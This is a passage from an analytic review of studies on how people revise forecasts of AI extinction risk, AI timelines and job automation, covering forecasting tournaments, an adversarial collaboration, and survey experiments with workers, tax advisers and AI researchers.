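2. They joined an online group of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. After a discussion they could revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The two sides debated, and everyone could revise again.
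4. Each merged group saw the forecasts and discussions of the other groups, and could revise one last time.

Participants met the other camp only after they had settled on an estimate and discussed it with people like themselves. The general experiments on advice suggest that this order makes persuasion harder, but the organisers needed the early forecasts to measure any revision.

The organisers said in their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting Persuasion Tournament*, that teams would write explanations to persuade others to change their views "in the right direction". Rewarding such persuasion is hard when the question is about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims, and that forecasting tournaments would need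 new methods to deal with this.

The XPT offered prizes for good explanations and for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, with the forecasting prizes payable after those dates. On some questions, participants also predicted their peers' forecasts and earned a reward for accuracy.

Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.4% but expects her peers' median forecast to be 3%. She can earn the peer-prediction reward by answering 3% while keeping her own forecast at 0.4%. The reward gives her a reason to find out what others believe, but not to agree with them. No prize depended on being right about extinction by 2100, and nobody who correctly predicted it would be alive to receive one.

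### Four months without agreement

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other dangers, but the gap was smaller. Clancy reports that domain experts' final median for the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%, less than three times the superforecasters' 4%.

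*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article reporting the results, concludes that neither side materially moved the other. If most people on both sides had moved halfway toward the other side's view, as the averaging benchmark recommends for equally competent strangers, the medians would have been close together.

Participants revised their AI timelines during the tournament, and superforecasters ended up agreeing more with one another while experts agreed less. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread (standard deviation) of estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among experts. The spread of estimates for when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts.

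One or two experts who moved to a very distant year might have caused that tripling, because a few extreme dates can greatly increase a standard deviation. The superforecasters' growing agreement isn't evidence that they were right. If they converged because they read the same comments, they may also have come to share the same errors.

The two groups were much closer on near-term events. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The groups have also been about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews.

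Readers of the results suspected the tournament hadn't given participants enough opportunity to persuade each other. Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, thought many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that comments and messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI.

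The Unjournal published two reviews of the tournament report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. The reviewers reportedly wanted more statistical inference, which is sensible because readers can't tell from medians alone whether a small change between stages is larger than chance would produce.

### A smaller and more intensive attempt

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the paper as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

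The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The search began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records in short-term forecasting, so the disagreement was not simply between good forecasters and experts.

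The project lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The research team moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. The researchers paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the maximum paid time, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

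Sceptics also had extra preparation. They read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The project therefore put more effort into showing sceptics the case for concern than into showing the concerned group the case against it.

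### How far each side moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Forecast | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Initial | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
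| Sceptics | Final | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Initial | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | Final | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The weight-on-advice formula can be applied to the medians, with each side's initial forecast as the advice to the other:

$$\text{sceptics: } \frac{0.12-0.10}{25-0.10}\approx 0.001 \qquad \text{concerned: } \frac{20-25}{0.10-25}\approx 0.20$$

Measured in percentage points, the sceptics closed about 0.1% of the initial gap and the concerned group about 20%. On this measure, the sceptics appear immovable, and the concerned group appears almost as open to advice as the students in Yaniv's experiment, who moved 27% of the way towards the advice.

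The two sides' revisions look much more alike in log-odds. The sceptics moved 0.26 bits and the concerned group 0.42, or about 3% and 5% of the initial 8.4-bit gap. Log-odds are the fairer scale because moving from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplied the sceptics' odds by 1.2, and a concerned participant who divided her odds by the same factor would have dropped from 25% to about 22%.

If each side had moved 27% of the way toward the other in log-odds, the sceptics would have ended at about 0.5% and the concerned group at about 6.5%, but neither group ended near those figures.

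Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the medians don't show. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered them and one only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell even though their median rose, because a few relatively high forecasts dominate the average. The two groups' ranges never overlapped. The highest forecast among the sceptics went from 3% to 2%, while the lowest among the concerned participants went from 4% to 2.4%.

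The backfire effect may or may not explain why the four sceptics moved away from their opponents, because nobody knows what they would have forecast if they had spent the eight weeks alone.

Small revisions are also common in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. The comparison is loose, since the scholars described their own changes in words and the AI participants gave numbers. Many scholarly collaborations also produce new experimental results, whereas the AI participants couldn't run an experiment on the fate of humanity in 2100.

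### Argument or news?

Even the small drop in the concerned group's forecasts may have had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion seemed to be shifting and a slowdown in AI research had become more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

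These three drops total 38 percentage points. The group's average fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total across its 11 members. If the three made no other revisions, people who cited policy account for about three-quarters of the group's decline.

The median is just as fragile, because with 11 people it is the sixth-highest forecast and one person can shift it. The group's median fell from 25% to 20%, the same change that one participant made because of the policy response.

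Of the other three, one gave no explanation. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a "takeover" in which AI gains control without destroying humanity, which is a different view of what AI would do with its power but not necessarily a more optimistic one. The last now better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. This is one of the few documented cases of an AI specialist revising a risk forecast because of a base rate. The base rate came from the reference class that the concerned group itself preferred, so the specialist could accept the correction without giving up the comparison.

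News from outside the project may have affected the forecasts. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a language model that drew wide public attention, and governments were beginning to respond. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The project had no control group. A second set of sceptical and concerned forecasters, paid to revise their estimates over the same eight weeks without talking to each other, would have shown how much the news alone changed their estimates.

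The choice of participants could have distorted the result in either direction. People picked for extreme opinions often give less extreme answers when asked again, which can look like persuasion. This effect was probably small here, because the researchers chose people by their earlier forecasts or reputations and then collected a fresh starting estimate. A bigger problem is that the sceptics had already been through the XPT and stayed below 1%, so anyone persuaded by its four months of argument wasn't eligible. Their starting forecasts may also have already taken the experts' opinions into account, in which case hearing those opinions again gave them no reason to change. The project is good evidence about committed opponents but much weaker evidence about a typical superforecaster or AI researcher.

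Open Philanthropy, which has a known interest in AI risk, funded the project, recommended participants, suggested reading for the sceptics and provided a speaker. If its involvement biased the project, it most likely pushed the sceptics towards greater worry. Since the sceptics hardly changed their views, this involvement is a poor explanation for the main result. However, it may have made the concerned group less varied by drawing many members from one professional network, and a different group of worried experts might have argued differently.

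### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other, as critics of the XPT had suspected. To check, the researchers asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents attributed to it.

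Sceptics and concerned participants could each state the other group's arguments. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned group argued that progress is fast and that nobody knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. They also expected AI systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

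This is fair evidence that each side knew the other's case, and Rosenberg and colleagues call it moderate. But participants may have been able to name an argument without appreciating its force, and some complained that their opponents misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. Six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one wasn't.

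The summaries also had gaps. Sceptics argued that even if AI dangerous enough to cause extinction comes eventually, 2100 is too soon. The researchers' list of arguments that concerned participants attributed to sceptics has no separate point about timing, although timing turned out to be one of the largest differences between the two sides. The concerned group argued that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right, but the list of arguments that sceptics attributed to them doesn't include this.

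That omission matters because the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions. Five steps at 80% each, as in the earlier example, have a 33% chance of all happening. The probability of extinction is therefore 33% if extinction requires all five steps, but 67% if survival does. People who expect survival by default will ask what could cause extinction, while people who think building a superior intelligence would probably lead to extinction will ask what could prevent it. They can repeat each other's arguments accurately without noticing that they started from different questions.

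Unfamiliarity with AI safety may still explain why some other people aren't worried. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, many AI experts had limited exposure to the field's main ideas, and those who knew least about them were the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because people who already worry have more reason to learn about it. The sceptics in the collaboration had spent a median of 80 hours on the question and still gave very low estimates, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

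### This decade or the next thousand years

The two sides' forecasts mostly stayed apart when everyone was asked to suppose that a particular event had happened by 2030. They should have converged if the sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. The researchers estimated that any single near-term crux could account for only about 5–10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might matter much more.

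Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Someone whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently expect to raise it sharply. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would soon be at 1% or higher, her probability today would have to be at least 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%. At 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or more. Her low expected revision therefore follows from her low probability and doesn't show that she is closed-minded.

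Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The table compares the two groups' median answers on four questions. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. "Severe harm" means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| What AI might do | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in bits |
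|---|---|---|---|
| Cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 0.12% | 20% | 7.7 |
| Kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 5.5 |
| Cause severe harm within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Become "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.3 |

The sceptics expected highly capable AI this century and considered it unsafe. Several said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was far too high. But they doubted that AI would overpower humanity so soon. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

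Two people could nearly agree about the risk over the next thousand years and still differ more than tenfold about the risk this century, because they expect the harm at different times. If the sceptics spread their 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years as a constant yearly risk, the chance by 2100 is only about 2.7%. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100.

The near-agreement over a thousand years is less impressive than it looks, because that question both allowed more time and counted outcomes much milder than extinction. The question about 60% of the population also changes the outcome but keeps the 2100 deadline, and it narrows the gap only from 7.7 bits to 5.5. This suggests that the longer period explains much of the remaining narrowing. But the thousand-year question counted low average well-being, which is a far broader condition than mass death, so we can't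 tell from this comparison how much.

### Would unbiased forecasters have converged?

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. They chose different reference classes for extinction and disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps. Sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

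In terms of Bayes' rule, the two groups started with different odds and assigned different likelihood ratios to the same arguments. Someone who thinks clever people could construct an equally convincing story whether or not AI is dangerous should give that story a likelihood ratio near 1, and hearing it for 80 hours should barely change her forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues based this explanation on what participants wrote and said, and had no separate measure of worldview to predict who would change their forecasts. The explanation fits the discussions well, but it comes close to restating that the two sides disagree.

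Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation for the XPT's failure to produce agreement. They argue that people with limited powers of reasoning may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the answer. This would make the lack of agreement less puzzling than if participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. They point to strong believers in AI risk, whose forecasts were particularly extreme for the long run but not for the short run.

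The pattern fits that account, but it could also arise without bias. Forecasters share a great deal of evidence about the next few years, such as recent test scores, which brings their forecasts closer together. They share very little evidence about 2100, so most of their original disagreement remains. Aumann's theorem allows unbiased people with different priors to keep disagreeing, and Little's result implies that their revisions could look the same as those of biased people.

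In the 2023 project, both groups indicated that it would be highly informative to learn, by 2030, that their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. Yet eight weeks of contact with capable people who firmly held the opposite view had almost no effect. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning, so a change of mind among peers would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. They also raise the possibility that people defer to their own social circle. Their data can't separate the two explanations, and a forecaster who relies on her peers may find it hard to tell which applies to her.

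## What does one expert forecast or argument do to people's AI expectations?

A single forecast or argument usually changes people's AI expectations modestly, if at all. German tax advisers who saw expert figures on automation moved their own estimates about a quarter of the way towards those figures, roughly as far as people move towards advice on other subjects. Americans who read that experts expected transformative AI by a certain year hardly changed their views on when jobs would disappear. In a small experiment, AI specialists showed no measurable change in attitude after reading one short text.

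Unlike some of the forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023, most of these people had no published forecast to defend, but many had a job or business at stake.

### Comparison groups and demand effects

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a message from that of outside news, which the eight-week project couldn't do. Chance decides who sees the message, and news affects both groups alike, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the experiment. In a before-and-after study without a control group, researchers ask the same people twice and attribute any change to the message, although the news or extra time to think may also have changed their answers.

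Randomisation doesn't remove demand effects, which occur when respondents give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who reads that experts predict mass automation and is then asked how worried she is can easily guess which answer that is. A control group that reads nothing gets no such hint, so a demand effect can look like persuasion.

Persuasion can also fade. A forecaster might go from 40% to 50% after reading an essay and be back at 41% a month later. A survey that ends a few minutes after she reads the essay would record a ten-point change, though only one point of it lasted.

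### Arrival dates for the American public

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different arrival year for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

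UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that the three messages, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences. Shorter timelines generally caused no more concern than longer ones. The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that people who read about rapid AI progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on timing didn't change meaningfully.

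Participants gave their dates only after reading the message, so nobody can calculate how far any individual moved. But the design allows a rough check against the experiments on advice. Suppose people would have named some year *T* without a message, and that they give the experts' year a weight of *w*. The average answers of the 2060 and 2026 groups should then differ by:

$$[T + w(2060 - T)] - [T + w(2026 - T)] = 34w$$

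The gap between the two groups doesn't depend on the starting year. With a weight of 0.27, as in Yaniv's experiment on historical dates, the groups would end up about nine years apart. A gap that large would be hard to describe as no meaningful change, so participants probably gave the experts' dates much less weight than Yaniv's students gave a stranger's guess.

This doesn't necessarily mean participants were stubborn. They were estimating when jobs would be lost, while the texts were about when a technology would arrive. A nurse could accept a forecast that AI will be able to do much of her work by 2030 without changing her answer much, because she expects hospitals to take decades to adopt it.

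Only the 2060 message significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found this date more credible than claims of imminent disruption. That would fit Yaniv's finding that well-informed people give less weight to advice far from their own opinion. But the result is fragile. If none of the three messages had an effect, there would still be up to a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test, and a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. The press release says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this conflicts with the abstract, which is the safer source.

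An average change close to zero can also result from changes in opposite directions. In another survey experiment on automation, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg found that people's responses depended on what they already believed about the future of work, with opposite effects on the policies they wanted. Something similar could explain the unchanged policy preferences in Menon and Zhang's survey.

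### German tax advisers

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested people who had money at stake and measured their estimates both before and after the message. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they surveyed German tax advisers, three-quarters of them self-employed. The final sample was 1,736 people, and half of their firms had nine employees or fewer. The experiment had three steps:

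1. Each adviser estimated what percentage of the core tasks in four occupations could be automated as of 2024. The occupations were tax clerk, certified tax assistant, tax adviser and auditor.
2. An animated chart showed the adviser's own estimates. For three randomly chosen groups it also showed expert figures, either for the two lower-skilled occupations, for the two higher-skilled ones or for all four. The control group saw only their own estimates.
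3. On a new screen, with no way to go back, everyone entered fresh estimates.

The expert figures came from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. For each occupation, it gives the share of core tasks that a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do. The experiment therefore measured beliefs about what current technology can do, not predictions of when a future event will happen or how likely it is.

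| Occupation | Expert figure | Advisers who started below it | Average rise after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The control group's estimates hardly changed on average. To see how much weight advisers gave the experts, take someone who first said that 50% of a tax clerk's tasks could be automated. The published regressions predict her second answer:

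$$\text{no expert figures: } 7.5 + 0.886 \times 50 \approx 52 \qquad \text{all four figures: } 24.6 + 0.766 \times 50 \approx 63$$

The experts' figure of 100% moved someone who started at 50% about 11 points further than she would have gone without it. That is about 0.22 of the 50-point gap, a share known as the weight on advice. For a tax adviser's own work, someone who started at 25% would move about 9 of the 37 points to the experts' 62%, a weight of 0.23. As far as the published results show, these starting points are close to the sample averages.

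The similarity of the two weights matters because 98% of respondents were tax advisers themselves. If they had accepted the news about their clerks but resisted it about their own jobs, motivated reasoning would have been an obvious possible explanation. Brüll and colleagues report weaker updating for tax advisers and say their beliefs stayed largely unchanged, but they base this on a "learning rate", which measures something slightly different from the average shift.

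If everyone gives the expert's figure a weight of *a*, each new estimate is (1 − *a*) times the old one plus *a* times the expert's. Two people who started 10 points apart end up 10 × (1 − *a*) points apart. The learning rate is the share by which such gaps shrink. For tax advisers, the gaps didn't measurably shrink, so the learning rate was close to zero. But the learning rate would be zero even if everyone raised their estimate by the same 9 points, because the gaps would stay the same. The average shift in the table is therefore better evidence on whether advisers resisted the figure for their own occupation, and it shows little sign that they did.

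Among people who first estimated that computers could do 50% of a tax clerk's tasks, those who saw the experts' figures for clerks (100%) and assistants moved only about 3 points further than the control group. Those who saw only the figures for tax advisers and auditors moved about 12 points further. Brüll and colleagues suggest that people generalised from one occupation to another. Perhaps 100% also seemed too extreme to believe, whereas learning that computers could do more than half of an auditor's tasks led people to conclude that clerks were more exposed than they had thought. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the estimates are imprecise. If this explanation is right, a moderate claim about a related occupation can sometimes persuade people more than an extreme claim about the occupation itself.

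### Did the advisers mean it?

Demand effects are a real possibility. The chart drew attention to the gap between the adviser's answer and the experts', and the next screen asked for a new answer, so an adviser could have moved closer to the experts' answer out of politeness.

Among advisers who had never heard of AI tools made for tax work, an average-sized revision raised the chance of clicking through to a page about such tools by 2.4 percentage points, from about 81%. The effect is small, but it partly checks what people reported, because clicking required an action rather than an agreeable answer. The effects on stated plans were larger: plans to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points, from 71%, and plans for staff training rose by about 5 points, from 76%.

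Expected profit growth rose by 2.6 points and expected wage growth by only 0.3. Plans to hire or dismiss staff didn't change. Brüll and colleagues also linked the survey to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements and found no effect on vacancies between April and August 2025. The vacancy result can't show whether the new beliefs faded, because they had no measurable effect on hiring plans even on the first day. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask for the estimates again months later.

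The sample may also differ from the profession as a whole. The researchers emailed more than 80,000 addresses, and the final sample is only about 2% of those invited, although it broadly resembles the profession in age, sex and region. For each occupation, between 19% and 31% of the final sample is missing from the comparison of first and second estimates. Randomisation keeps the groups comparable as long as people dropped out of each group for the same reasons, but we can't infer from it how the other 98% would have responded.

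This experiment also can't test for asymmetric updating, because nearly everyone started too low and so had to revise upward. Many firm owners also welcomed the higher figure. About 72% of the control group saw automation as an opportunity, and the information raised this share by 5.4 points. The same people might have revised less towards a figure that implied a threat to their profits.

### Workers and their own occupations

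Employees have more reason than employers to fear estimates of how automatable a job is. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) used the Job-Futuromat in a representative online survey in Germany to tell a treatment group how automatable their own jobs were. They compared this group with people who weren't told, as planned in the trial's registration, *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers' labor-market expectations* (2022).

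Like the tax advisers, workers tended to underestimate automation, especially those in highly automatable occupations. The information made them more concerned about their professional future, changed their expectations of their working environment, and made them more willing to take further training. That willingness rose by about five percentage points among workers in highly automatable occupations, which substantially narrowed the gap with workers in less automatable ones. The results are about attitudes and intentions, so they can't be converted into a weight on advice or compared with a change in an AI timeline.

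Workers' concern rose, so they didn't simply dismiss the unwelcome news. But the experiment doesn't show whether they took it seriously enough, since their concern may have risen far less than it should have. Demand effects are also possible, because a worker who has just read that machines could do most of her job may feel she ought to express interest in a course.

Brüll and colleagues describe work by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the German workers' intentions and Menon and Zhang's policy results. The studies differ in samples, countries and wording, so we can't assume that people who revise their expectations will also change their plans in a predictable way.

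### AI specialists and a short reading

AI specialists may already know the standard arguments, in which case they would learn less from a single text. Severin Field tested this in the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which he sent to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 people who responded, about 10%, included academics, engineers and a small number of AI safety researchers.

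Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. One was a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another was an extract from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid near-term progress. A *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as the baseline.

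Before and after the reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. One statement, which 42% agreed with at the start, was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Another was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The statements measured attitudes, and respondents gave no date for AGI or probability of catastrophe, so even a clear effect wouldn't show how far their timelines had moved.

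Respondents leaned slightly more towards concern after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They also responded similarly to the alarming texts and the baseline article. Field suggests that the experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change, and that they may be defensive about them.

The data are too thin to support that explanation. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Before the reading, answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. When two groups of 22 with that spread are compared on their answers afterwards, the margin of error is:

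$$1.96 \times 1.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{22} + \frac{1}{22}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The experiment gives some evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one. The survey could easily miss a half-point shift in opinion on its 1-to-5 scale. Comparing each person's two answers would be more precise if people answer consistently, but modest effects would still be hard to detect with samples this small.

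Dropout is a further problem, since 24 of the 111 respondents left before the final part. Suppose twenty people read an alarming essay and half of them think the risk is overstated. If five of those sceptics quit in annoyance, the share of sceptics falls from 50% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered both times, but the result then describes only those who stayed, who may be more open to the argument than those who left.

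In written comments, two specialists rejected the argument by disputing whether a past trend was a fair guide to AI. One objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph and said that, by the same reasoning, transistors would shrink below the smallest possible length. The other compared the argument to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person.

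### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced AI, presenting arguments to them and asking for their responses. Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Field later drew his nine statements from objections that researchers raised in 42 of these interviews.

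Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said it had, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. If the interview had no lasting effect on anyone missing from the follow-up, the share who were affected would be about 43% of all 97.

This survey allowed time for the effect to fade, unlike one that ends straight after people read a text. The follow-up also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release can't explain the answers. But a "yes" doesn't show which belief changed, in which direction or by how much. Someone could truthfully answer yes because she came away with a new counterargument or because she had doubled her estimate of the risk.

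There was also no control group, and the interviewer was the one who asked about the interview's effect. A researcher who had enjoyed an hour of conversation might not want to say it had made no difference. Half is a surprisingly high share given how little AI specialists and superforecasters changed each other's forecasts in 2022 and 2023, but the two results are compatible because people can believe a conversation affected them even if it would have changed their forecasts by only a percentage point or two.

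Gates also tested reading materials on machine-learning researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that these researchers preferred texts aimed at their own field, which tended to be technical rather than philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. Similarly, readers in Field's survey found Russell's text the most convincing. But preferring a text is only weak evidence of being persuaded by it. The texts Field's respondents liked better did not measurably change their views more than the others did, and a reader may approve of an essay because she already agrees with it.

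### An evening at Harvard

The largest shift in a stated probability comes from a study with a weak design. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

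Before and after the event, people anonymously gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. That condition probably raises the answers, so they aren't comparable with forecasts that allow for regulation.

Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would move someone who started at the average by the same amount. If the audience thought Soares put the chance of disaster at, say, 97.5%, they gave his view a weight of about 0.14.

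The median rose much further, from 50% to 70%, partly because of the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. A change from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a 20-point rise, while a change from 41% to 59% would not register. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

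People who knew less about the subject moved further. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

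All these groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. We would expect this pattern from Bayes' rule, because the others were more likely to have heard the arguments before. Gates noticed a similar but uncertain tendency for the interviews to have more lasting effects on researchers who were new to AI safety.

Newcomers may also have been more sensitive to what the speaker and the rest of the room seemed to think, and such demand effects would produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when an evening of unfamiliar arguments could have led people to rate their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

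The sample of ten experts is too small to draw conclusions from. Eight didn't change their answer and two lowered it. If rises and falls were equally likely, both changes would be downward a quarter of the time. The ten called themselves experts at a public lecture, so their answers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

The audience was unusual from the start. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with such a title may also be more open to its argument than most. The study had no control group or follow-up, and one of its two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness was being measured. It shows that a receptive audience gave higher answers at the end of the evening, but not how long the change lasted or how much of it the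 arguments themselves caused.

### The missing experiment on base rates

Participants in these studies saw dates forecast by experts, expert judgements about tasks, or arguments. No study randomly assigned people with a stake in an AI milestone to see a base rate for it. The tax adviser experiment came closest, since its participants had a financial stake and it used a control group and collected numerical estimates before and after the message.

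The Job-Futuromat's figures count the tasks that machines could do today. They aren't base rates, because they don't record how often comparable occupations went on to disappear. Brüll and colleagues stress that a score of 100% for tax clerks doesn't predict that they will lose their jobs. Occupations with high scores have tended to grow more slowly, but some have still gained workers.

To give the same people a base rate, researchers could list the occupations that experts had previously rated at least 80% automatable and count how many lost half their jobs within ten years. They could then ask tax clerks for the probability that their own occupation will shrink that much by 2036, show the count to a random half of them, and ask everyone again. Repeating the experiment with firm owners and with people whose work is unrelated to tax would help show whether those who stand to lose respond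 differently from those who stand to gain or have no stake.

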